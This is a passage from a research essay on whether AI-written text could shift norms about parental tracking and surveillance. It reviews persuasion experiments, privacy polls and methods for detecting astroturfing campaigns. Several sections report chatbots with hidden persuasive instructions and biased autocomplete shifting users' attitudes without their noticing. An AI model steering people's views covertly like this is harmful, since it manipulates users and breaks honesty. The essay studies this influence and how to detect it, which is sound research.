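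Some features of the study probably made persuasion easier than usual, such as paying participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. On the other hand, participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content. The persuasion also wasn't entirely unnoticed, since the covert group was 0.13 SD more inclined than the control group to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

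### A large effect that most people missed

Covert influence isn't always weak. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested autocomplete, software that suggests how to continue a sentence. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote short essays on public issues, some of them with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, the people given this assistant had moved towards its position.

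Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people who used the autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of autocomplete users who accepted no suggestions.

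The second experiment measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about one of four subjects, such as fracking or the death penalty. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side among people who wrote with it, but not among those who wrote without it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither made a difference. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

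The shift of nearly half a point is about the same as the 0.49 points that Kalla and his colleagues found for one open conversation on a five-point scale, and about ten times the 0.05 points for eight weeks of covert mentions. The comparison is rough because the studies used different questions, but it suggests that covert persuasion about basic income was weak because it was rare and brief, not because people failed to notice it. The biased autocomplete, by contrast, repeatedly made suggestions to people who were already writing about the issue.

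If a mother is writing a forum post about whether to track her son and her phone keeps suggesting phrases about peace of mind, she might become more favourable to tracking even if she rejects every suggestion. Such suggestions could more plausibly cause a noticeable shift than a story in which a father glances at his phone in the background. They are also less of a background influence, because the suggestions in the experiments were arguments.

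Autocomplete would cause lasting drift only if each shift in attitude survived until the next time the person wrote about the subject. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured attitudes only soon after the writing task and did not test whether repeated use increased the effect. Most people probably don't write about school testing or parental tracking often, so each shift might fade long before the next.

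Whether the assistant was deliberately biased also matters. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had American voters discuss policy with models that were either instructed to argue one side or left to behave as usual. The instruction shifted attitudes by more than 10 percentage points relative to ordinary conversations. The ordinary conversations had no detectable effect, even though the researchers had found strong positions on particular topics in the models' answers to survey questions. This is evidence against drift from models' default habits, at least in conversation. But the study was designed to rule out effects large enough to matter after one conversation, and much smaller effects could still cause drift.

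### How quickly the effects fade

Kalla's team ran another test during the first four weeks, mainly to check that their hidden instructions worked. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot presented social media as good for mental health to half of them and gave the other half a balanced account. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one, and the difference was still 0.101 SD three weeks later.

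The researchers had removed the instructions by then, but they kept asking about social media. The difference stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several more weeks, then fell to 0.027 SD by the ninth week and was no longer statistically significant. People retained about 81% to 88% of the shift each week, depending on which surveys are compared. The true range could be wider because each estimate of the difference had a margin of error of about 0.08 SD.

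If a weekly shift in attitude fades at this rate, the total levels off at five to eight times the weekly effect. To hold readers 0.1 SD from where they started, stories would need to add 0.012 to 0.019 SD every week, or 0.004 to 0.006 SD per scene for someone who reads three casual tracking scenes a week. That is too small to measure directly, because a single-scene experiment would need about 1.25 million readers to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.005 SD.

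The effects faded at different rates for different questions. One question asked whether scientists agree that social media is harmful. People who had heard the favourable case scored 0.19 SD lower on this belief at first, and still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks later. The belief is about what other people think, much like the norms that tracking stories might affect. If effects on such beliefs fade more slowly than effects on people's own attitudes, they can build up to a higher ceiling. But this was only one of five questions, in an analysis the researchers had not preregistered, and by the ninth week this difference wasn't significant either.

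Results from open persuasion are similar over the first month. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a political conversation remained after one month, which implies that about 80% of the effect carried over from each week to the next. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that moral judgements were still shifted after about two weeks, but only 47 people completed that follow-up.

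The longest follow-up comes from the contests between AI systems and expert persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,782 participants again 5 to 10 months after the conversations (median 10). AI had shifted these people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversations and by 1.9 points at the follow-up (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

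At a steady 80% a week, almost nothing would have remained after ten months. About a seventh of AI's effect did remain, so fading probably slows down over time, with most of the shift disappearing in weeks and a small part lasting much longer. The simple model leaves out this lasting part, so it may underestimate the effect over years. If stories add 0.005 SD a week and a seventh of that never fades, the lasting part would grow by about 0.04 SD a year and reach nearly 0.4 SD after a decade.

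That calculation assumes that the effect remaining at ten months is permanent, and that each week's remainder adds fully to the last. Neither has been shown. The 1.9 points also followed conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, in which AI argued for a position as persuasively as it could. The figure is best treated as an upper bound on the effect of one encounter with AI text after several months, since a passing detail would presumably have far less effect. The share of the initial effect that lasts is harder to bound, because some effects of fiction have grown over two weeks instead of fading. Stories might therefore have a smaller initial effect, but more of it might last.

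### Rising exposure and social influence

Even if each effect fades fast, attitudes can keep moving as long as exposure keeps rising, because more exposure raises the limit on the total effect. People are using AI more, and some of this use may lead to further use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial, run with OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for personal conversations rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among participants asked to discuss personal matters with it, and fell from 20.2% to 19.0% among those who discussed impersonal subjects.

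People who tried confiding in a machine became more willing to do it again, without anyone having to argue that it was normal. Doing so would expose them to more of what the machine writes. The trial measured preferences only at the start and the end, so it can't show whether they changed gradually or in the first few days. In the same paper's laboratory experiments, one five-minute conversation was enough to make a difference. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger.

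People may also become more open to a chatbot as they get used to it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found in *Tailored to you* that, over successive sessions, participants felt closer to a chatbot, considered it more competent and told it more about themselves. If familiarity made the chatbot's writing more persuasive, the weekly effect would grow even if people read no more of it. The study did not test this, and in the experiment on basic income, people who trusted the chatbot more at the start did not shift significantly further than others.

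Social influence could also add to the effect. A parent whose attitude has shifted slightly may write a slightly warmer post about tracking. That post may influence her neighbours, whose posts then influence her. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, modelled this process for AI tools that edit people's posts. They first asked language models to improve posts on contested topics without changing the meaning. One model, Gemma 3 12B, made posts more favourable to their subject on every topic except atheism.

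In their mathematical model, everyone repeatedly averages their original opinion with the opinions that they see in other people's edited posts. The weight they give their original opinion is λ, and *m* is the share of a writer's opinion that survives editing, with the AI's own leaning making up the rest. If everyone is equally stubborn, everyone uses the AI and influence is evenly balanced across the network, then:

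long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)]

If people give their original opinion a weight of 0.1 and editing preserves 90% of what they meant, the long-run shift is 4.7 times the bias the AI introduces in one round of edits. If they give it a weight of 0.5, the multiplier drops to 0.9, so the network doesn't amplify the bias. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom used the AI, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias from one round of edits.

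These multipliers depend on how stubborn people are assumed to be, and the simulations did not measure real people's attitudes. Average opinion also levelled off because everyone in the model keeps returning to a fixed original opinion. In reality, starting opinions can change between generations. Children who grow up among parents who track may begin with a more relaxed view of tracking than their parents' generation did, and each generation could then start closer to the AI's position. This would allow drift over decades, but it is speculation.

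### What sceptics and proponents can claim

Sceptics have the stronger evidence about size. Kalla's team shifted opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, even with willing users and an issue chosen because opinions on it should be easy to move. If people retain about 80% of a shift each week, steady exposure produces most of its eventual effect within three months. A sceptic can reasonably doubt that years of AI-written stories would matter much if the first twelve weeks did so little.

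Nobody has observed small effects of AI building up. Proponents of drift can argue that the best experiment barely tested repetition, because it delivered about one persuasive conversation per person. They can also point to the large unnoticed effect of autocomplete and to the part of AI's influence that lasts for months. If the influence of story details also partly lasts, the sceptics' three-month plateau is wrong. Nobody has measured whether it does, and an effect close to zero would leave almost nothing to accumulate, however slowly it faded.

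A longer experiment could show whether these effects add up or fade. Researchers could offer families an app that generates bedtime stories. For a randomly chosen half of the families, the stories would include several scenes a week in which parents casually track their children. The other half would receive the same stories without those scenes. After a year, the app would remove the scenes for some of the first group, and the study would continue for another year. Every few months, parents would estimate how many other parents track their children and say whether parents should.

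If the effects fade quickly, the gap between the groups should stop widening within a few months and close soon after the scenes disappear. If part of the effect lasts, the gap should keep widening into the second year, and some of it should remain among families who no longer see the scenes. A gap that held steady and closed once the scenes were gone would support a more limited worry, that AI text can shift attitudes while people keep reading it but can't move them further each year.

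With a single survey, such a study would need about 20,000 families to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.04 SD. Kalla's team asked participants the same questions several times beforehand and used the answers, along with other information about them, to make their estimate about as precise as a simple comparison of five times as many people. Doing the same before the stories begin would reduce the number of families needed to roughly 4,000. To include social influence, researchers would have to assign whole schools instead of separate families, so that parents in the first group could talk to others whose children heard similar stories. That version would need many schools and considerably more families, because families at one school tend to resemble each other.

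## What could move norms about privacy, monitoring and AI

Outside an experiment, stories about tracking compete with everything else that changes how people feel about being watched, including the apps themselves, their price, scandals, laws and what friends do. Attitudes to privacy seem easier to shift than party loyalties, but the best evidence for this comes from changes in people's circumstances, not from fiction. American opinion of AI has moved in the opposite direction from what we would expect if upbeat AI-written text were shaping it.

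### Why these norms may be easy to move

Many people have no firm view on monitoring. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June survey of 1,003 American adults, found that 28% were not sure whether they would give up more privacy for less crime and terrorism. 38% said they wouldn't, and 34% said they would.

Even people who have a view on privacy may not hold it firmly. *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information* (Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, 2015) describes an experiment in which shoppers received either an untraceable $10 gift card or a $12 card linked to their name, and could then swap. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, but only 9.7% of those who started with the other card gave up $2 to become anonymous. People seem to value privacy more when they already have it. Someone who has carried a tracking app since she was eight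 may therefore mind the lack of privacy less than her mother would have at the same age.

People also take cues from one another. Acquisti and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers asked people about illegal or questionable things they had done and, after each answer, showed them an invented figure for how many others had admitted the same. High figures made people more willing to admit to other sensitive behaviour. This is fairly direct evidence that a false descriptive norm can change what people do about privacy, since nobody had argued for openness.

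The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a reason why privacy norms vary so much. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting it belongs to, such as a family or a clinic. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, she describes these norms using five parameters. Changing any one of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable:

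| Parameter | In the tracking story | A change that might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The daughter's phone | A friend who reports on her |
| Subject | A girl of 15 | A woman of 25 |
| Recipient | Her father | Her employer |
| Type of information | Her location | Her messages |
| Transmission principle | She knows about it | He does it secretly |

The British poll on tracking apps fits this account, since about half of the respondents accepted the app only if the child knew. Acceptance also depends on who is monitored. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 75% of Americans found it acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of suspected terrorists, compared with 33% for children and 17% for pregnant women.

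If norms are this specific, a shift in one may not spread to others. *Acceptance and self-protection in government, commercial, and interpersonal surveillance contexts*, a survey of 356 American internet users, found that people accepted monitoring by institutions and by other individuals to different degrees. Thousands of government-commissioned stories about loving fathers might make readers more relaxed about fathers without changing their opinion of the government.

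Nissenbaum's theory also helps distinguish harmful drift from an ordinary change of mind. In passages from her book *Privacy in Context* that Internet2 reproduces, she says that habit and convention partly shape what people expect, so a practice can become a norm just by becoming common. But she also asks whether the norm serves the purposes of its setting and wider moral values. If one purpose of a family is to raise children who can manage alone, a critic could object to tracking a 22-year-old even if everyone involved had got used to it.

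### Experience of the product

A parent who already uses a tracking app has better evidence about it than any story provides. If she checks it twice a day, she sees her son's location 14 times a week, while in a week of heavy reading she might come across perhaps three scenes where a character checks one. She also learns things that stories may leave out, such as how often the battery dies or how her son reacts when she mentions where he was.

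Experience can change a norm even without stories. Acquisti and colleagues describe a study in Helsinki in which researchers installed monitoring equipment in people's homes. At first, family members changed how they talked and whether they walked around naked. But after someone accidentally walked naked past the sensors, they worried less about doing it again, and over time the families got used to being monitored.

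Product settings can have a large effect too. Among members of Carnegie Mellon University's Facebook network, the share who showed their birthday publicly fell from over 80% in 2005 to under 20% in 2011. The share who showed their high school had also been falling, but it roughly doubled between 2009 and 2010, after Facebook changed the default for high schools but not for birthdays. The new default reversed a trend of several years, and it's unlikely that most users had changed their minds about privacy.

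Stories should therefore matter most to people who have no experience with the product. For tracking, this group includes adults without children. For a household AI that listens to family arguments, it includes nearly everyone.

### Television and support for surveillance

Studies of television come closest to testing whether entertainment makes people accept monitoring. In October 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden leaked details of mass surveillance by America's National Security Agency (NSA), the political scientist Amy Zegart had YouGov survey 1,000 Americans. Of those who watched spy series frequently or occasionally, 44% approved of the agency's collection of phone and internet records, compared with 29% of those who rarely or never watched them (Zegart, 2013, *Real Spies, Fake Spies, NSA, and More*).

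That gap is about 0.4 SD, more than twice the difference in belief between heavier and lighter television viewers in cultivation surveys. A few spy series are unlikely to influence people more than television as a whole does, so much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to watch. Zegart found that frequent viewers were also more favourable to the NSA when she looked only at men or only at Democrats, but these comparisons don't account for many other differences between viewers. In the Hoover Institution's *How Fake Spies Ruin Real Intelligence*, she accepts that *24*, which often showed torture favourably, may have attracted people who already approved of harsh interrogation.

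People's attitudes to privacy seem to affect what they watch. *The Guilty Pleasure of Watching Like Big Brother* (2007), a doctoral dissertation, surveyed people on how often they watched 18 reality programmes. Those who thought one should care about other people's privacy, even when those people don't protect it themselves, tended to avoid such programmes. The dissertation treats the attitude as the cause, but its survey can't rule out that watching weakened the attitude.

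Other studies controlled for more characteristics or looked at news, but the outcomes they measured are less closely related to monitoring in the home. For *Fear, Authority, and Justice* (2004), Holbert, Shah and Kwak used two national surveys with more than 3,000 respondents each and controlled for nine characteristics, including education, ideology and religion. People who watched police reality shows such as *Cops* or crime dramas were more likely to support the death penalty, and those who watched the reality shows were also more likely to own a handgun. The police departments that took part in the reality shows had full editorial control over what aired, so an interested party was openly shaping entertainment. But the surveys included no questions about surveillance.

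The communication researcher Dietram Scheufele asked about police powers in a survey of nearly 800 people in one New York county in autumn 2001. According to ScienceBlog's *Post-9/11 TV news drove liberals toward a harder line*, about 20% of liberals who watched little television wanted the police to have more powers, compared with 41% of liberals who watched a lot of television news. Among conservatives, the figure was 50% to 60% however much they watched. This looks like mainstreaming, with heavy viewing associated with a smaller gap between the groups. By contrast, liberals who read newspapers heavily were less willing than light readers to restrict free speech. However, the television coverage repeatedly showed a real attack, which is very different from an incidental detail.

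None of these four studies assigned anyone to watch anything, so their results are all correlations. The gift-card and disclosure experiments give much firmer evidence of cause, but they changed people's starting position and their beliefs about others. They are evidence that privacy norms can move, but provide little evidence about whether fiction moves them.

### Doorbell footage as entertainment

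The argument over *Ring Nation* is about whether entertainment could make monitoring seem ordinary. The programme, a collection of funny home videos that includes clips from Ring doorbell cameras, began in September 2022 on dozens of channels in over 70 American cities, according to WTOP's *Why ‘Ring Nation’ may be the most dystopian show on TV* (2022). Amazon owns both Ring and MGM, the studio that makes the programme. CBS News' *Amazon is turning Ring security videos into TV show* reports that MGM promised marriage proposals, neighbours saving neighbours and silly animals.

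Benjamin (2024) argues in *Squeeveillance* that cuteness helps to normalise doorbell cameras. Viewers who coo over a mountain lion in somebody's front yard don't think about the camera that filmed it or who else can see the footage. By enjoying and sharing the clip, they also treat the camera as legitimate. According to HeraldNet's *Sober thoughts about funny doorbell camera videos*, more than 40 civil rights groups wanted Amazon to cancel its programme of these videos. A spokeswoman replied that the programme gets permission from each video's owner and from anyone identifiable in it.

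Benjamin's argument is theoretical and doesn't measure any effect on viewers. The first episode may also have contained less surveillance than its critics expected. Popular Science's *Amazon’s Ring Nation quietly premieres on cable TV in 35 states* found that most of the clips came from phones and small action cameras, and only two or three seemed to come from Ring owners. The programme has one advantage over AI-written fiction in influencing norms. Its clips show real households, so a viewer can reasonably treat them as evidence that people like her own these cameras.

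### When resignation looks like approval

People may accept monitoring because they have given up on avoiding it. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow describe "digital resignation", in which people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow consider it a rational response to constant data collection and argue that ordinary corporate practices encourage it. In *Data capitalism and the user*, Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini describe a related attitude, privacy cynicism, which combines powerlessness and resignation with uncertainty and mistrust.

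Resignation may help explain the "privacy paradox", the gap between how much people say they care about privacy and how little they do to protect it. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, cites a study in which nearly 90% of respondents were highly concerned about privacy, yet almost 90% agreed to give their name and address for a loyalty card. One explanation is that people give in to an immediate reward and regret it later. Cofone's explanation is that people can't tell what harm will follow.

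He tested the two explanations by putting a price on commitment and on flexibility. People who fear temptation should want to commit in advance, whereas people who are uncertain should want to be able to change their minds as they learn more. Participants preferred flexibility, which supports his explanation. If he is right, a parent who taps "agree" on a tracking app's data policy reveals very little about what she thinks of the policy.

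A survey can count resignation as approval. Suppose a pollster asks 100 parents whether it is acceptable for a tracking company to record their family's movements. Thirty like the idea and 30 reject it. The other 40 dislike it but think it's unavoidable, and half of them answer "acceptable", so the poll finds 50% approval. If three-quarters of the resigned parents answer that way five years later, approval rises to 60%, although nobody likes the practice any better. Asking parents whether they would stop the company if they could do so without giving anything up would distinguish those who are resigned from those who approve.

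Resignation doesn't always turn into approval. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 57% of Americans thought the government was monitoring citizens' locations through GPS data, but only 6% thought this was always acceptable. Most said it was acceptable only during a criminal investigation. People can therefore believe for some time that monitoring is common while still believing strongly that it is wrong, at least when a government does it.

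### Where opinion has gone

If the growth of AI-written text were making Americans more relaxed about surveillance, recent polls should show some sign of it. YouGov (2025) had asked many of the same questions a year before the 2026 survey:

| Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would give up more privacy for less crime and terrorism | 42% | 34% |
| Collecting Americans' phone and internet data is justified | 24% | 20% |
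| The government goes too far in collecting this data | 43% | 48% |
| Acceptable to monitor suspected terrorists online | 84% | 75% |
| Acceptable to monitor politicians online | 66% | 54% |

Each survey has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the second and third changes could be chance, but the others are probably real. All five changes were toward less acceptance. In March 2017, 35% were willing to give up more privacy, so the 2026 figure was almost back to its level of nine years earlier.

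Politics is a more likely explanation for changing views of government surveillance than anything people read in stories. In 2025, 74% of Republicans but 10% of Democrats approved of how Donald Trump was handling government surveillance, and overall disapproval rose from 42% to 51% over the following year. Government surveillance is therefore a poor example of an unsettled norm. Parental tracking has no such link to a party, and neither survey asked about it.

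On AI, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults in June how its increased use in daily life made them feel. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives the answers since 2021:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
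| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

People have become more worried about AI. Absorbing attitudes from AI-written text should have had the opposite effect, because that text tends to be positive in tone and models seem to favour AI when they give career advice. The change also wasn't gradual, since almost all of it happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was new and constantly in the news. Concern has hardly moved since, while the amount of AI text on the web has grown enormously. Among young adults, however, worry has kept rising and excitement has fallen, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026).

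Job losses are an obvious rival cause. TechSpot (2026) reports that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. By June 2026, technology companies had cut more than 96,000 jobs that year, according to The Next Web (2026).

The trend is evidence against a large effect of upbeat text, but it could hide a small one. A shift of 0.1 SD towards enthusiasm would lower the share of people who are more concerned than excited by about 4 points, which Pew Research Center's surveys could detect if nothing else changed. But news about layoffs could easily cancel out that drop, and concern might have reached 56% without the upbeat text.

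People's views of AI in general may also not predict what they accept at home. The Next Web reports that many people use products with AI features, such as smart speakers (35%), without thinking of them as AI. Someone can worry about AI's effect on the economy and still find it normal to have a speaker listening in the kitchen. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026) found that more Americans expected AI to harm the economy than to help it, but they were split on how it would affect their own lives.

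Fiction could push views of AI either way. For decades, films have shown machines turning on people, and a model trained on such plots might write a menacing household robot as readily as a kindly one. If these stories affect readers the way crime drama affected viewers in Jamieson and Romer's study, menacing robots might make readers uneasy without changing what they think real AI can do.

### Telling the effect of stories from the effect of apps

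If approval of parental tracking rose by five points over the next few years, stories would be only one possible cause. More parents might have installed the apps, or seen their friends do so. Phone makers might have made location sharing free or switched it on by default. A new privacy law could also raise approval because, as Acquisti and colleagues note, people worry less when they know regulation exists. A scandal in which an app company sold children's locations would lower approval.

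Tracking apps are the hardest rival to exclude, because they spread over the same years as AI-written text and push in the same direction. But the two causes predict different answers:

| What to compare | If the apps caused the shift | If stories caused the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes most | Families who use an app, and their friends | Heavy readers, including those who don't know anyone with an app |
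| Estimates of how many parents track | Move towards the true figure | Move towards the share shown in stories, even if it is wrong |
| Timing | Follows installations | Follows reading, even if installations have levelled off |
| Details people accept | What the apps really do | What the stories repeat |

Mistakes in how AI-written stories depict monitoring would be especially informative. Suppose that in real families most teenagers know about the tracking app, but in AI-written stories the father usually tracks his daughter without telling her. If heavy readers of these stories became more willing to accept secret tracking and app users did not, the apps would be a poor explanation for the change.

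Pollsters could use Nissenbaum's parameters to make another comparison, by asking about an employer who tracks staff by phone. This uses the same technology but rarely appears in stories about families. If approval of tracking rose for both employers and fathers, familiarity with the technology or a general change of mood would be a better explanation than the stories. If approval rose only for fathers, among people who have no tracking app, that would be consistent with the stories having changed attitudes.

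Even this pattern would not be proof, because people who read many family stories may differ from other people in ways the pollsters didn't measure. Comparing only people without an app could also hide part of a real effect. If a story makes a mother more comfortable with tracking and she then installs the app, she drops out of the comparison.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by studying a norm about something families can't yet buy. If approval of a household AI that settles family arguments rose before it went on sale, experience with the product could not be the cause. Researchers would still have to rule out news coverage and advertising, which usually appear before the product does.

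## How astroturfing is detected, and what detection misses

If polls showed that heavy readers of family stories had changed their minds about tracking, the cause could be AI models' default habits or astroturfing, a centrally organised campaign whose participants pose as independent citizens. Researchers can often find astroturfing on social media because the accounts repeat one another. They are much less likely to find a campaign made up of varied, unremarkable stories.

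### Three separate questions

Someone investigating posts about parental tracking could ask whether a machine wrote them, whether the accounts that posted them work together, and whether the posts as a whole favour one side. Almost any combination of answers is possible, though people often take an answer to one question as an answer to the others.

| Example | Machine-written | Coordinated | Leans one way |
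|---|---|---|---|
| Secret service staff type posts praising one candidate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unconnected parents write that tracking reassures them | No | No | Yes |
| Parents on both sides use AI to tidy up their posts | Yes | No | No |
| One firm runs many AI accounts that post only recipes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unconnected authors use a model that tends to make tracking look routine | Yes | No | Yes |

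The last row shows default drift. An AI-text detector would flag those stories, but it would also flag the tidied-up posts, and a search for coordination should find nothing.

Platforms usually look for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning groups of accounts or sites that work together while hiding their identities or their connection. This definition doesn't depend on who or what wrote the text, or on whether the text is true.

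### Building a coordination network

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general method that most later work follows. It starts from the assumption that ordinary users act more or less independently, so a surprising similarity between accounts needs an explanation.

1. Record what each account did, such as which links it shared and when.
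2. Connect each account to the items it used.
3. Give rare items more weight than popular ones.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
5. Keep only the links that are too strong to be chance.
6. Read what the remaining clusters of accounts posted.

In a hypothetical forum with 1,000 accounts, 500 share a news story, 500 share a school calendar and only 10 share a review of a tracking app. Account A shares all three. Account B shares the news story and the review, and account C shares the news story and the calendar.

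One common weighting, which Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use, is:

weight = ln(1 + *N*/*n*)

*N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that used the item. The news story and the calendar each get a weight of ln(3), or 1.10, and the review gets ln(101), or 4.62. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for accounts with no items in common to 1 for accounts with the same pattern of sharing. Researchers add up the squared weights of the items that two accounts have in common, then divide by the product of the accounts' lengths, where an account's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For A and B, that gives 22.5 / (4.87 × 4.74), or 0.97.

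| Pair | Items in common | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

Without weights, A looks equally close to B and C. The weights distinguish the two pairs because half the forum shared the calendar, while hardly anyone shared the review.

A similarity of 0.97 could still be due to chance, since each account posted so little. Silva and colleagues leave out accounts with fewer than 10 relevant posts. To test for chance, they randomly reassign items to accounts 100,000 times, keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity roughly the same, and count how often the random similarity is at least as high as the real one.

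Checking how often chance would produce the same similarity can change which accounts look suspicious. In data on a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same similarity, about 0.74. Chance produced a value that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair, because people who post constantly end up sharing most of the popular items.

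Comparing many accounts also produces false matches. A forum of 1,000 accounts has 499,500 possible pairs, so a test with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 5,000 of them by chance. Silva and colleagues therefore use their scores to rank suspects, not to estimate the probability of guilt.

Other methods also consider timing. In *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) give a shared action less weight the further apart in time two accounts take it. They also analyse links, hashtags and other kinds of action separately before combining them. They report better results than earlier methods.

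### Five kinds of trace

Pacheco and colleagues tried their approach on five sets of Twitter data, with a different trace in each.

| What accounts had in common | Setting | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Account names | 1.5 million accounts | Among others, six accounts that swapped seven names, some for Donald Trump and some against, apparently to raise money from both sides |
| Images | Protests in Hong Kong | 315 accounts in three clusters, one for the protests and two against |
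| Sequences of hashtags | 2018 American midterm elections | 1,809 accounts, many of them using an app that tweeted at Trump after gun deaths |
| Retweets | Syrian civil war | One group that praised the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation, and one that attacked them |
| Posting times | Cryptocurrency | Groups that talked up the same coins together, plus unrelated spam and advertising |

The people behind the gun-control app and those running the fundraising accounts were doing very different things, but both left strong traces of coordination. Pacheco and colleagues say their method can't identify intent. It doesn't identify bots either. In two of the three cases where they could check, bot-detection software rated most of the coordinated accounts as human-like.

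### The South Korean case

Researchers rarely know for certain which accounts belonged to a campaign, so they can't easily tell how well a detection method works. South Korea's 2012 presidential election is an exception, because prosecutors obtained a list. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) describes how an opposition politician found an agent of the National Intelligence Service in an office used for the campaign, less than ten days before the vote. She locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted files, but prosecutors still found emails on her computers that listed Twitter accounts, their passwords and the agents responsible for them. The court records contain 1,008 account names belonging to 716 accounts.

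Keller and colleagues found 702 of these accounts in a 10% sample of tweets from June to December 2012. The agents tweeted mostly in office hours and less at weekends, when ordinary Koreans tweeted most. About 45,000 of their roughly 100,000 original tweets had the same text as a tweet from another agent account, and more than 85% of these copies appeared within a minute of each other.

The researchers' explanation comes from principal–agent theory in economics, in which a principal pays an agent to do a job but can't fully see how well the agent does it. The agency's managers wanted to change public opinion, which is hard to measure, so they asked for regular reports on things they could count, such as tweets sent and followers gained. An agent could meet those targets by running dozens of accounts and pasting the same message into each. Inventing a believable person for every account would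 have taken far longer and earned nothing extra. Keller and colleagues argue that any campaign with hired staff will have some version of this problem and therefore leave similar traces.

They then searched for accounts that prosecutors had missed: those whose retweets came mostly from known agents, and those connected to known agents through identical tweets or retweets within the same minute. The paper reports 921 further suspects in its introduction but 834 accounts in its section on checking them.

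Most of these suspects probably belonged to the campaign. They posted mainly during office hours and favoured the same words as the known agents, especially about North Korea. When the researchers checked later, fewer than 10% of the suspects were still active, compared with 40% of a random sample of users and 0.5% of the known accounts. But Twitter had suspended about 18% of the suspects found through identical tweets and only 2% of the known accounts, so a few suspects may have been ordinary spammers.

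The search also depended on the court's list. Other clusters of accounts posted identical messages, but when the researchers read these, they found unrelated bots and stock phrases asking new users to follow back. Without known agents to start from, they would have had to judge every cluster by its content.

Finding the extra accounts also affects estimates of influence. About 40% of the retweets that the known accounts received came from inside the campaign, and a researcher who didn't know this would have counted them as public support. Even with the suspected accounts included, the campaign produced just over 1% of the original Korean-language tweets in the sample.

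### From one campaign to 46

If hired staff always cut corners, other campaigns should show the same traces. In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022), Schoch, Keller and colleagues collected 46 campaigns, all but one from data released by Twitter, and focused on the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. They counted an account as detected if it posted the same tweet as another account within a minute, or repeatedly retweeted the same messages within a minute of another account. This simple rule found an average of 74% of a campaign's accounts.

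For several campaigns, the researchers also drew comparison groups of ordinary users who lived in the same country, tweeted about as often and used the same hashtags. In the American part of the Russian Internet Research Agency's campaign, the rule caught more than 80% of the agency's accounts and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary ones. The researchers tested the rule on a genuine grassroots campaign too, in which Germans encouraged each other to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Its members coordinated openly to some extent, but the rule flagged them about as rarely as random users.

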